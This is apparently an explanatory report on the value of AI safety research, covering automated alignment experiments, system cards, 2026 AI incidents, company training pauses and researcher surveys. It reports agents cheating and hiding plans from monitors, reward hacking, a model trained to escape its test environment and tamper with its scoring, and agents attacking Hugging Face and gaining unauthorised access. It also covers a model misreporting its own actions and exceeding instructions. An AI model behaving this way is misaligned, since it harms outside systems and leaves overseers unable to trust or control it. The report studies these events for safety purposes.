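Methods that give precise control over a system's behaviour could serve the wrong people, which is the risk Critch described. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests looking for ways to prevent an AI takeover without providing such fine control, and calls for every technical alignment paper to include a short assessment of how people could misuse its method.

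Evaluating models can also advance their capabilities, because developers train models to do well on tests. GPQA, a set of science questions, was meant to help researchers learn to supervise systems that know more than people. By 2026, Wang and colleagues were using it as half of their measure of general knowledge. A test of whether models lie under pressure is a safer target for developers, because a model can't improve its score just by knowing more.

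## Experiments in which AI systems do safety research

The case for moving able people into safety research assumes that people will keep doing most of it. AI systems may soon do much of the work under human direction, an approach people in the field call automated safety research. If so, new recruits would matter less, or for different reasons.

Two trials in early 2026 suggested that AI systems could already do safety research on some problems. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced faults such as political bias in language models with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Wen and colleagues think that alignment has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue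 them.

### Ten failures that tests can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to look for training methods that would correct ten failures in small open models.

| Failure | What the tests penalise |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request disguised to get past safeguards |
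| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or other data |
| Power seeking | Taking an advantage by covert or harmful means |
| Deception | Saying under pressure what the model knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape the answer |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
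| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. An agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
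2. An AI monitor read the code and rejected it if it used the tests' own data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it for the others to build on.

The score on each test was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

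If training raises a model's honesty from 40 to 85 per cent, it closes 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75 per cent of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests scores 43 per cent overall, less than one that closes 50 per cent on all three. The program disqualified any method that significantly worsened the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

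According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results for all ten failures on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are better evidence than a high score on the original tests, because agents that trained against a single test found nothing that carried over to others.

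The agents weren't very inventive. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. In a single trial without the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 per cent. Human ideas therefore contributed to the results even when no human suggested a method.

Some agents also cheated. A monitor that read their reasoning found attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but a few tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its cheating in its reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models might not.

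In a further trial, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Many people hope that each generation of AI will help to align the next, and this trial is a small-scale version of that. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was helping to train (156 against 158 on a general index of capability), and the trial used the same kind of automated audit to choose the winner and to report its success. It also covered only the ten failures, while a company has to deal with others too.

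The first version of the work was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

### The best of 150 against the best of four

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored in the same way. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

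Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general ability. With even one trial run, a researcher might have noticed and fixed the problem.

The agents also had more attempts, with about 150 scored methods for each failure compared with about four human ideas. If the two groups' ideas were equally good, the agents would have the best one for any given failure 97 per cent of the time, and for all seven failures about four times in five. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. If random error typically moved each score by three points, the top scorer among 150 equally good methods would appear about eight points better than it was.

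For deception, Anthropic reports that its agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The human figure is the average of six people's proposals, while the agents' figure comes from their best methods. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

The agents' low cost is harder to dismiss. Each agent used about $4 of computing an hour, not counting the chips that trained the small models, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than eight hours of one researcher's time. When a problem has a trustworthy score, a company can now run a long search for less than it would pay one expert to suggest an untested idea.

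Chen and colleagues also compared 30 new runs that started from a human idea with 30 runs that chose their own. The human ideas made no noticeable difference. But both groups of runs had read the same literature, so the comparison tests only whether experts improve on what they and their colleagues have already published.

### The same model on questions without a score

A month earlier, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had tested Opus 4.8 on two questions that could not be settled by a score, taken from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One paper, written in part by researchers at the British AI Security Institute, was about how to describe and control the personas language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when the data given to a prediction model no longer resemble its training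 data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model and more for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computers and running hundreds of experiments. Most of Kirgis's collaborators had expected them to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents handled failure badly. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several signals without success and concluded that no suitable signal existed, which one of the authors called "a huge leap".

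The agents also failed to use criticism. Separate AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The study was small. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. Some of the team, including Kapoor and Narayanan, acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made most of the same mistakes on one of the questions, and neither paper was close to acceptance.

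The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they gave the same model different kinds of work. Chen's agents received a score after every attempt and lost little more than half an hour on a bad idea. Kirgis's agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach. Alignment research includes both kinds of work, in unknown proportions.

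### Choosing what to measure

Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, AI systems search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI could also build the tests. They asked Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for AI research agents and revise them over ten rounds. A good benchmark had to be valid but hard, so lower scores on it were better.

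Without human guidance, the model produced a benchmark that was almost useless for telling strong models apart, since Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. Human researchers also asked for a benchmark on whether authors' replies to peer reviewers resolve the criticism. Opus 5 scored 83 when the researchers gave only a one-sentence instruction, but 66 when they wrote a detailed specification and chose the sources. Muse Spark's own score fell from 84 to 44. On a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, detailed guidance lowered Opus 5's score only from 91 to 84.

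The unaided result comes from a single run, and each benchmark had only ten tasks. The humans also supplied better sources, so their judgement may not explain the whole improvement. Still, human advice added a lot here, where the agents had to decide what to test and how, but little in Chen's experiment, where they already had a good set of tests.

### What the companies report about their own research

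The most direct evidence on how far AI has automated research comes from companies' descriptions of their own work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

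OpenAI reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. This measures how long the agents run, not how much they achieve. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judge the results.

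Anthropic made similar claims in *When AI builds itself*, published in June. It reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, and that deciding which problems matter remained the main gap. These companies have commercial reasons to look advanced, and outsiders can't check most of the figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on the subject as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases.

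OpenAI's figures also don't separate safety research from capability research. If AI speeds up both equally, safety research doesn't advance relative to capability research. AI may well speed up capability research more, because capabilities are easier to score. Chen and colleagues warn of this too, since some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume" that safety will keep pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate warning about the dangers of faster progress at the same time and called on companies to slow down voluntarily.

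### Whether machines would dwarf human work

If AI systems soon did the work of 99,000 average safety researchers, an additional person would lower the risk of catastrophe by less than 0.2 in a million in the logarithmic model, compared with 16 in a million today. By Bostrom's reasoning about timing, much of that person's earlier work would also lose value, because the AI systems would have done it soon afterwards anyway.

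This calculation treats human and machine work as interchangeable, but they may be complements. In an invented example, a project takes ten weeks: eight to build and run experiments, and two for people to choose the question and judge the results. If AI makes the first part twenty times faster, the project takes 2.4 weeks, two of which are still human work. Someone who could choose and judge at least as well in half the time would shorten the original project by 10 per cent, but the new one by 42 per cent. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

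So the same forecast can support opposite career advice. A researcher who plans to make small improvements to known methods for reducing sycophancy should expect AI systems to do that work better than she can. But if she can find a dangerous failure that nobody has a test for, and build a good test, she gives thousands of AI systems something useful to work on. She has to do this before developers rely on those systems.

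### Whether people could trust the results

Carlsmith's essay on using AI for AI safety presents the plan as a race between two feedback loops, since better AI can speed up both capability research and the work that keeps AI safe. He hopes to use the period when AI systems can do a lot of safety work but can't yet overpower us. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he recommends starting with experimental work, whose results are easier to check. AI systems could then help develop better ways of judging harder research, by examining both the work itself and how the system produced it.

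An obvious objection is that this plan uses systems of unknown reliability on a problem of unknown difficulty. Human researchers also make mistakes and face the same problem, but Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that errors will be harder to catch in research done by AI systems. Training rewards an AI system for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that people miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would make, or rely on arguments that no human can follow.

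Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the AI Security Institute, worry about this even if no system is scheming. They are concerned about the final judgement of whether the next system is safe, which has to combine many indirect pieces of evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that a new system is misaligned, and copies of one model design three tests for it. Each test always passes an aligned system and wrongly passes a misaligned one 10 per cent of the time. If the new system passes all three and the tests' errors are independent, the chance that it is misaligned falls to 0.1 per cent. If the tests all have the same blind spot, it falls only to 9 per cent. A shared blind spot is quite possible, because copies of the same model designed all three tests.

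Errors can also accumulate, because each generation of AI systems would help to approve the next. If every approval had a 5 per cent chance of letting through a misaligned system, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 40 per cent. An honest failure to find a solution would be much less dangerous, because people would know about it and could stop.

A scheming system would make matters worse, because it could do excellent work on problems that people can check and sabotage the rest. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak warns that if models began to scheme, it would be hard even to measure their alignment. Even without scheming, he doesn't think current alignment is good enough to hand the work over, noting that models are still sometimes dishonest and exploit flaws in their goals.

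Chen's experiment is compatible with all of this. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public tests partly because they accept Bowkis's argument that automating work people can't judge well would be more dangerous. Their results make it likely that AI will soon take over much of the measurable part of alignment research. How much remains depends on where alignment lies on Olah's scale of difficulty. Most of the work may be measurable if alignment is about as hard as developing the steam engine, but if it requires a new way of thinking, the rejected papers are more relevant evidence than Chen's results.

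### The skills that would become scarce

If the main dangers are failures that tests can capture, the field will need people who discover new failures and turn them into tests that are hard to game. It would have less use for researchers who mainly refine existing methods, the "Iterators" whom employers have preferred until now.

Kirgis's results suggest that research judgement is scarce. Someone has to recognise when an experiment was too small to support its conclusion, or when a project needs a new approach rather than another caveat. People usually learn this through years of research. If agents take over the routine parts of that work, the field may also lose its usual way of training people to supervise the agents.

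Bowkis and colleagues want more work on scalable oversight and on how training on easy tasks affects behaviour on hard ones. This calls for theorists and people skilled at weighing evidence from related sources. If scheming is the greater danger, experts in interpretability and computer security become more important, since they could look for hidden aims and limit the damage an untrustworthy AI could do. If the AI systems' work can't be made trustworthy in time, the scarcest people may be those who can persuade companies and governments to wait until it is.

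## Evidence from deployed systems and release decisions

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 and again in September, then shelved a new model that had done badly in alignment tests. Anthropic also stopped part of its training for several weeks that year. Safety research could have contributed by providing methods that make models behave better, tests that reveal problems, or findings that lead a company to change its plans.

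### Whether newer models behave better

Developers publish a system card with each major model, which reports its results on capability and safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* called that model, released in late 2025, "broadly well-aligned". Claude Mythos Preview followed in spring 2026. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of its card, reports that Anthropic considered it the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. By July, according to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 was the most aligned model yet on an automated behavioural audit.

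The two claims about Mythos Preview are compatible if, as Barak argues, the stakes are rising faster than alignment is improving. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as high.

Alignment risk also rose in Anthropic's own assessments while the company was reporting better alignment. *System Card: Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) rates that model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic also rated Opus 5's risk as very low, but higher than that of models released before Mythos Preview.

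These ratings are judgements rather than points on a scale. Anthropic rated Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated very low. It considered Opus 5 no more capable overall and found no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 System Card* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risks from deployment "remain low", but that conclusion isn't directly comparable because it also covers weapons and automated AI research.

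Audit scores are easier to compare when Anthropic gives the same audit to several models at once, as it did with Opus 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. Comparisons between system cards are less reliable because the company keeps adding and revising tests. Opus 5 made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. In internal use, it tried to get round safety controls or gain illegitimate access to something in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses, about the same rate as Mythos 5. At ten million responses a day, that could mean almost a thousand attempts daily.

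OpenAI reports a much larger improvement. *Path to Astra* (2026) compares Astra, the company's flagship model, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on very hard or impossible tasks that tempted them to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. If there were a hundred tests, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent. OpenAI had also worked specifically on making Astra stay within its authority, so a test of another kind of misbehaviour might rank the models differently.

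Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests disguised to get past safeguards and obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. The share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, almost a fivefold reduction. But if each attempt independently had an 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten disguises would still have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one past Astra, unless another safeguard caught it.

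The companies made nearly all of these measurements themselves. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Opus 5, though the AI Security Institute and other outsiders ran some. Independent reviews are more critical. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often seem much less aligned in use than their system cards suggest. For example, they barely seem to try on tasks whose results are very hard to check. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's honesty about its limits, but argues that some of its reassuring conclusions rely on comparisons that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt. Both critiques suggest that the published scores miss some of what users care about, though neither shows that newer models are worse than older ones.

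### Testing, going back and trying again

If no single test is reliable, a developer can use many and correct the model whenever one of them finds a problem. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls this approach "bumpers", after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. As he describes it in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, it works as follows:

1. Developers train a model with existing methods.
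2. They audit it at several points during training, using many largely independent techniques, such as interpretability and attempts to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If they see a sign of misalignment, they look for the cause.
4. They return to a version from before the problem arose, change the training and try again.
5. They repeat this until the audits find nothing. If the same problem keeps coming back, they change their plans.
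6. After release they keep monitoring the model, and go back to step 3 if necessary.

Bowman intends this for the first systems with roughly human-expert abilities. He doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough by then to predict whether a given attempt will succeed. He is betting that the process will end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that passes all the audits will very probably be aligned.

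Passing the same audits is stronger evidence that a model is aligned when training methods are better. Suppose the audits never fail an aligned model and wrongly pass 5 per cent of misaligned ones. If training produces an aligned model four times out of five, only about 1 per cent of the models that pass are misaligned. If it does so only one time in five, about 17 per cent of them are.

Each round also favours models that can pass the audits, whether or not they are aligned. Bowman thinks an excellent set of audits might withstand thousands of rounds, while two or three weak ones might fail after a few. He also expects the approach to become less reliable once systems are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, and hopes AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then.

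Anthropic has used the method on its most advanced models. In February 2026, it noticed that Mythos Preview was exploiting flaws in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It also added excessive caveats to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had been building tools to watch for such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7, where it had noticed reward hacking only late in training.

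By spring Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and people had to rule on every task that its review tools flagged. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It found problems in more than a tenth of the tasks. This is a rare direct observation of safety work falling behind because it lacked people and good systems, though much of the labour it lacked was careful checking rather than discovery.

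### A model trained on the flawed tasks

Anthropic later tried to find out what this checking had prevented. It deliberately trained a large model on 80 real tasks that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model escaped its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. It also gave advice on biological weapons when it expected a grader to reward it. The same model without this training misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations, as did several models Anthropic had released.

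This experiment is stronger evidence that safety methods work than the trend across system cards, because Anthropic could compare a model with an earlier version of itself. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic's account of the experiment, describes the model as a plausible proxy for what a real training run might produce without the company's precautions. The experiment may exaggerate the effect of those precautions, since flawed tasks made up a larger share of training than they would in an ordinary run. All the attacks were also simulated. But the experiment gives some support to the claim that safety progress affects the outcome of advanced AI, because it links a particular precaution to a kind of behaviour that caused real incidents that summer.

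### The incidents of July and August

The most serious incident was the July attack by OpenAI's agents, which began while the company was testing several models' ability to exploit software flaws. The agents coordinated without permission, and their main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person had told them to do any of this. Many were looking for ways to cheat on tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

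OpenAI had precautions that it didn't apply. It monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, although it made this estimate with hindsight. In another trial, giving a model the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't grasp the significance of that access, and OpenAI didn't change any decision that could have prevented the attack.

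Some knowledge was missing too. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI had not foreseen that training models to work in teams might lead them to form teams of their own. One of the outside investigators titled her account on the blog Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, considers the attack more a systems problem than an alignment problem, while *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. The evidence favours Haldar on how OpenAI could have stopped this attack, since ordinary monitoring would probably have been enough. But monitoring would not have changed what the agents were inclined to do, and OpenAI itself accepts that safeguards can't replace good alignment as models become more capable.

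Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during outside tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given them access. Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It also blames two faults in the models: they may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so its tests had already revealed them. But it had neither removed them nor made sure that the test environment could contain them.

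In August the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. This case is harder to blame on a neglected precaution, because the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. Better monitoring might have stopped the model sooner, but nobody yet knows how to train a model to reliably respect limits on what it is authorised to do.

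Anthropic disclosed other lapses in its August risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. In another, training exposed models' private reasoning to pressure from graders, which developers try to avoid because it can teach a model to hide its thinking. In both cases the company knew the right precaution and failed to take it.

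### From findings to pauses

Several findings led companies to change their plans between August and the end of September.

| Company and month | What it found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The causes of the July attack, and signs that Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity | Paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Unauthorised actions by its models in outside tests | Paused some security tests, and higher-risk training for several weeks |
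| OpenAI, September | An agent that got past an internet filter during training | Paused training of its most advanced models |
| OpenAI, September | More deception and overreach in GPT-6.1 Astra than in its predecessor | Cancelled the model's October release |

OpenAI's August pause followed both an accident and an evaluation. By early August, the company had evidence that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without human help, which its rules class as a "Critical" capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the resulting slowdown. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), those rules committed OpenAI to pausing at that level, and the company said its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. Yet OpenAI's *Pacing model development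 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the attack as one of two developments behind the pause.

The tests probably influenced the decision, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they would have been enough without the attack. The company used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring. The monitoring now uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the systems it monitors, and OpenAI chose to accept this part of the safety tax on a real system. But in September, after training had resumed, another agent still got past a restriction on internet access and used a public chatbot. Training of OpenAI's most advanced models was still on hold at the end of the month, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

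The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of alignment tests affecting a release. The model didn't always report its own actions accurately and tended to go beyond its instructions without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model corrected an earlier tendency to be lazy, so training it to do more may have made it overreach, though OpenAI hasn't said so. The company plans to keep the underlying model and train it again, much as Bowman recommends.

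OpenAI gave up something valuable by cancelling the release just before its annual developer conference, on the day Anthropic launched a new model. But it was also under political and legal pressure, which made a bad test result more likely to delay a release than usual. The US Senate had planned a hearing on rogue AI agents for that week, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from releasing new models without outside safety checks.

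The result also makes the apparent trend towards better behaviour less clear. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, but the next version was worse on some of the same qualities.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

A finding is more likely to change a decision if the company has already promised to act on it. Anthropic used to promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risk. According to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic Abandons Core AI Safety Promise*, which relays a report in *TIME*, the company now promises to be more open about risks and to match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts. It would delay development only if it considered itself the leader in AI and the risk of catastrophe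 significant.

Under these terms, convincing evidence of danger is no longer enough to stop the company. If the company is ahead half the time, a finding that would once have stopped it has at most a 50% chance of stopping it now, even though the research is just as good.

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic said in August it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. The reason for the change is the familiar fear that less careful rivals will overtake a developer that pauses alone. OpenAI, which had kept a commitment to pause, paused that month.

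Still, Anthropic stopped some of its higher-risk training that summer, though no pledge required it. In the spring it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. Withdrawing the promise made a pause less certain, but didn't stop the company from acting on what it learned. It would be harder to act on a finding that called for a long halt while a rival was ahead.

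### Why the effect of research is hard to isolate

We can't tell from incident counts whether safety research is working, because capabilities and use have grown at the same time. Suppose a company has one serious incident in one year and four in the next, while its agents do ten times as many tasks. Incidents per task have fallen by 60 per cent. Better safety methods could explain the fall, but so could a change in the kind of work the agents do. Wider monitoring also uncovers incidents that would have gone unnoticed, so improvements in safety can increase the number of recorded incidents.

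No comparable company has built equally advanced models without any safety research. Anthropic's deliberately mistrained model and OpenAI's trials with and without its usual safeguards provide partial comparisons, but each tests a particular precaution on current systems. They don't show what another able researcher would have added, or whether product engineers would have found the same solutions. Since companies do most of the measuring and choose what to publish, outsiders may not hear about a test that a company ignored.

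Independent investigators could remove some of this uncertainty. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. METR now wants deeper investigations of such incidents, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These investigations would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. The answers would also help show whom the field should recruit. Companies need more security engineers and people with the authority to stop a run if most incidents come from neglected precautions, but they need researchers who can find better precautions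 if the models misbehaved despite the existing ones.

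## Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Nobody can observe how the future would go both with more safety research and with less, so several groups have asked informed people for estimates. Most of these groups asked how dangerous AI is or whether safety deserves more attention, and very few asked what extra research would achieve.

### The 2021 survey on too little research

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* gives the wording. The first question was how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. The second question was the same, except that it gave the cause as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people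 (38 per cent) replied.

The median answer to the first question was 20 per cent and the mean was about 30 per cent. For the second, the median was 30 per cent and the mean was about 40 per cent. Individual answers ranged from a few per cent or less to more than 90 per cent. One safety researcher added that a few more hours' thought, or a change of mood, could easily move the figures by tens of percentage points. In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger advises caution about the results because many people attached such caveats and because people's views may have affected whether they replied.

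The first question bears directly on whether safety progress affects the outcome of advanced AI, since a high answer implies that enough research would have prevented the loss. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible, or that developers would ignore the research, should give a low answer to the first question but might give a high one to the second. One respondent answered 15 per cent to the first and 50 per cent to the second.

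But "enough" research could mean twice as much or a hundred times as much, so the answers alone don't show how much one more researcher is worth. Suppose it means a field of 100,000 people, which would otherwise stay at 1,100. With logarithmic returns, the median answer of 20 per cent then makes the next recruit worth about 40 in a million. This is more than the 16 in a million calculated earlier, because the earlier model assumed that the first 1,100 people had already achieved most of the 20-point reduction. The recruit would be worth 4 in a million with an answer of 2 per cent, and about 180 in a million with an answer of 90 per cent. Specialists who agreed on everything else in the model could therefore differ by a factor of 45 on the recruit's value.

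Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, had questioned a similar group in August 2020, with replies from 75 of the 135 prominent safety and governance researchers they contacted (56 per cent). The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 10 per cent and the mean was 23 per cent. These figures should have been higher than Bensinger's, because they covered every way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, including misuse. However, different people answered the two surveys, and some may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction. A commenter on Bensinger's results suggested that estimates may also be high because people who think the best possible future is vastly better than a merely good one will count many pleasant futures as drastic losses.

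Both surveys predate ChatGPT and most of the field's growth, so they record what specialists believed at the time.

### What machine-learning researchers want

Katja Grace has led four surveys of a much broader population for the research group AI Impacts. The group published the latest results in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

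| Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | Want more safety research | Median risk of extinction or similar | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% | Not asked | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% | 10% | 2042 |

High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation instead, the forecast changed from 2042 to 2098. The two descriptions sound almost equivalent, so neither date is a firm basis for choosing a career.

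The fourth column gives the share who think society should prioritise safety research "more" or "much more" than it does now. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, also found that a strong majority favoured prioritising it. The share in AI Impacts' surveys has barely changed since 2022, although safety's share of conference papers rose from 1.0 to 4.2 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Because respondents were judging against a larger field each year, the steady share suggests that the amount of safety research they want has grown too.

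AI Impacts defines safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities. Its examples include interpretability and long-term existential risk, but also bias and policy research. A respondent who wanted more work on discriminatory hiring software could therefore be among the 72 per cent.

The 2023 survey also asked specifically about alignment, and the answers give less support to the argument that the most capable researchers should work on it. AI Impacts used the computer scientist Stuart Russell's description of the problem, in which a highly capable system pursues exactly the goal people give it and may push anything the goal leaves out to an extreme. Of the respondents, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents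 did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

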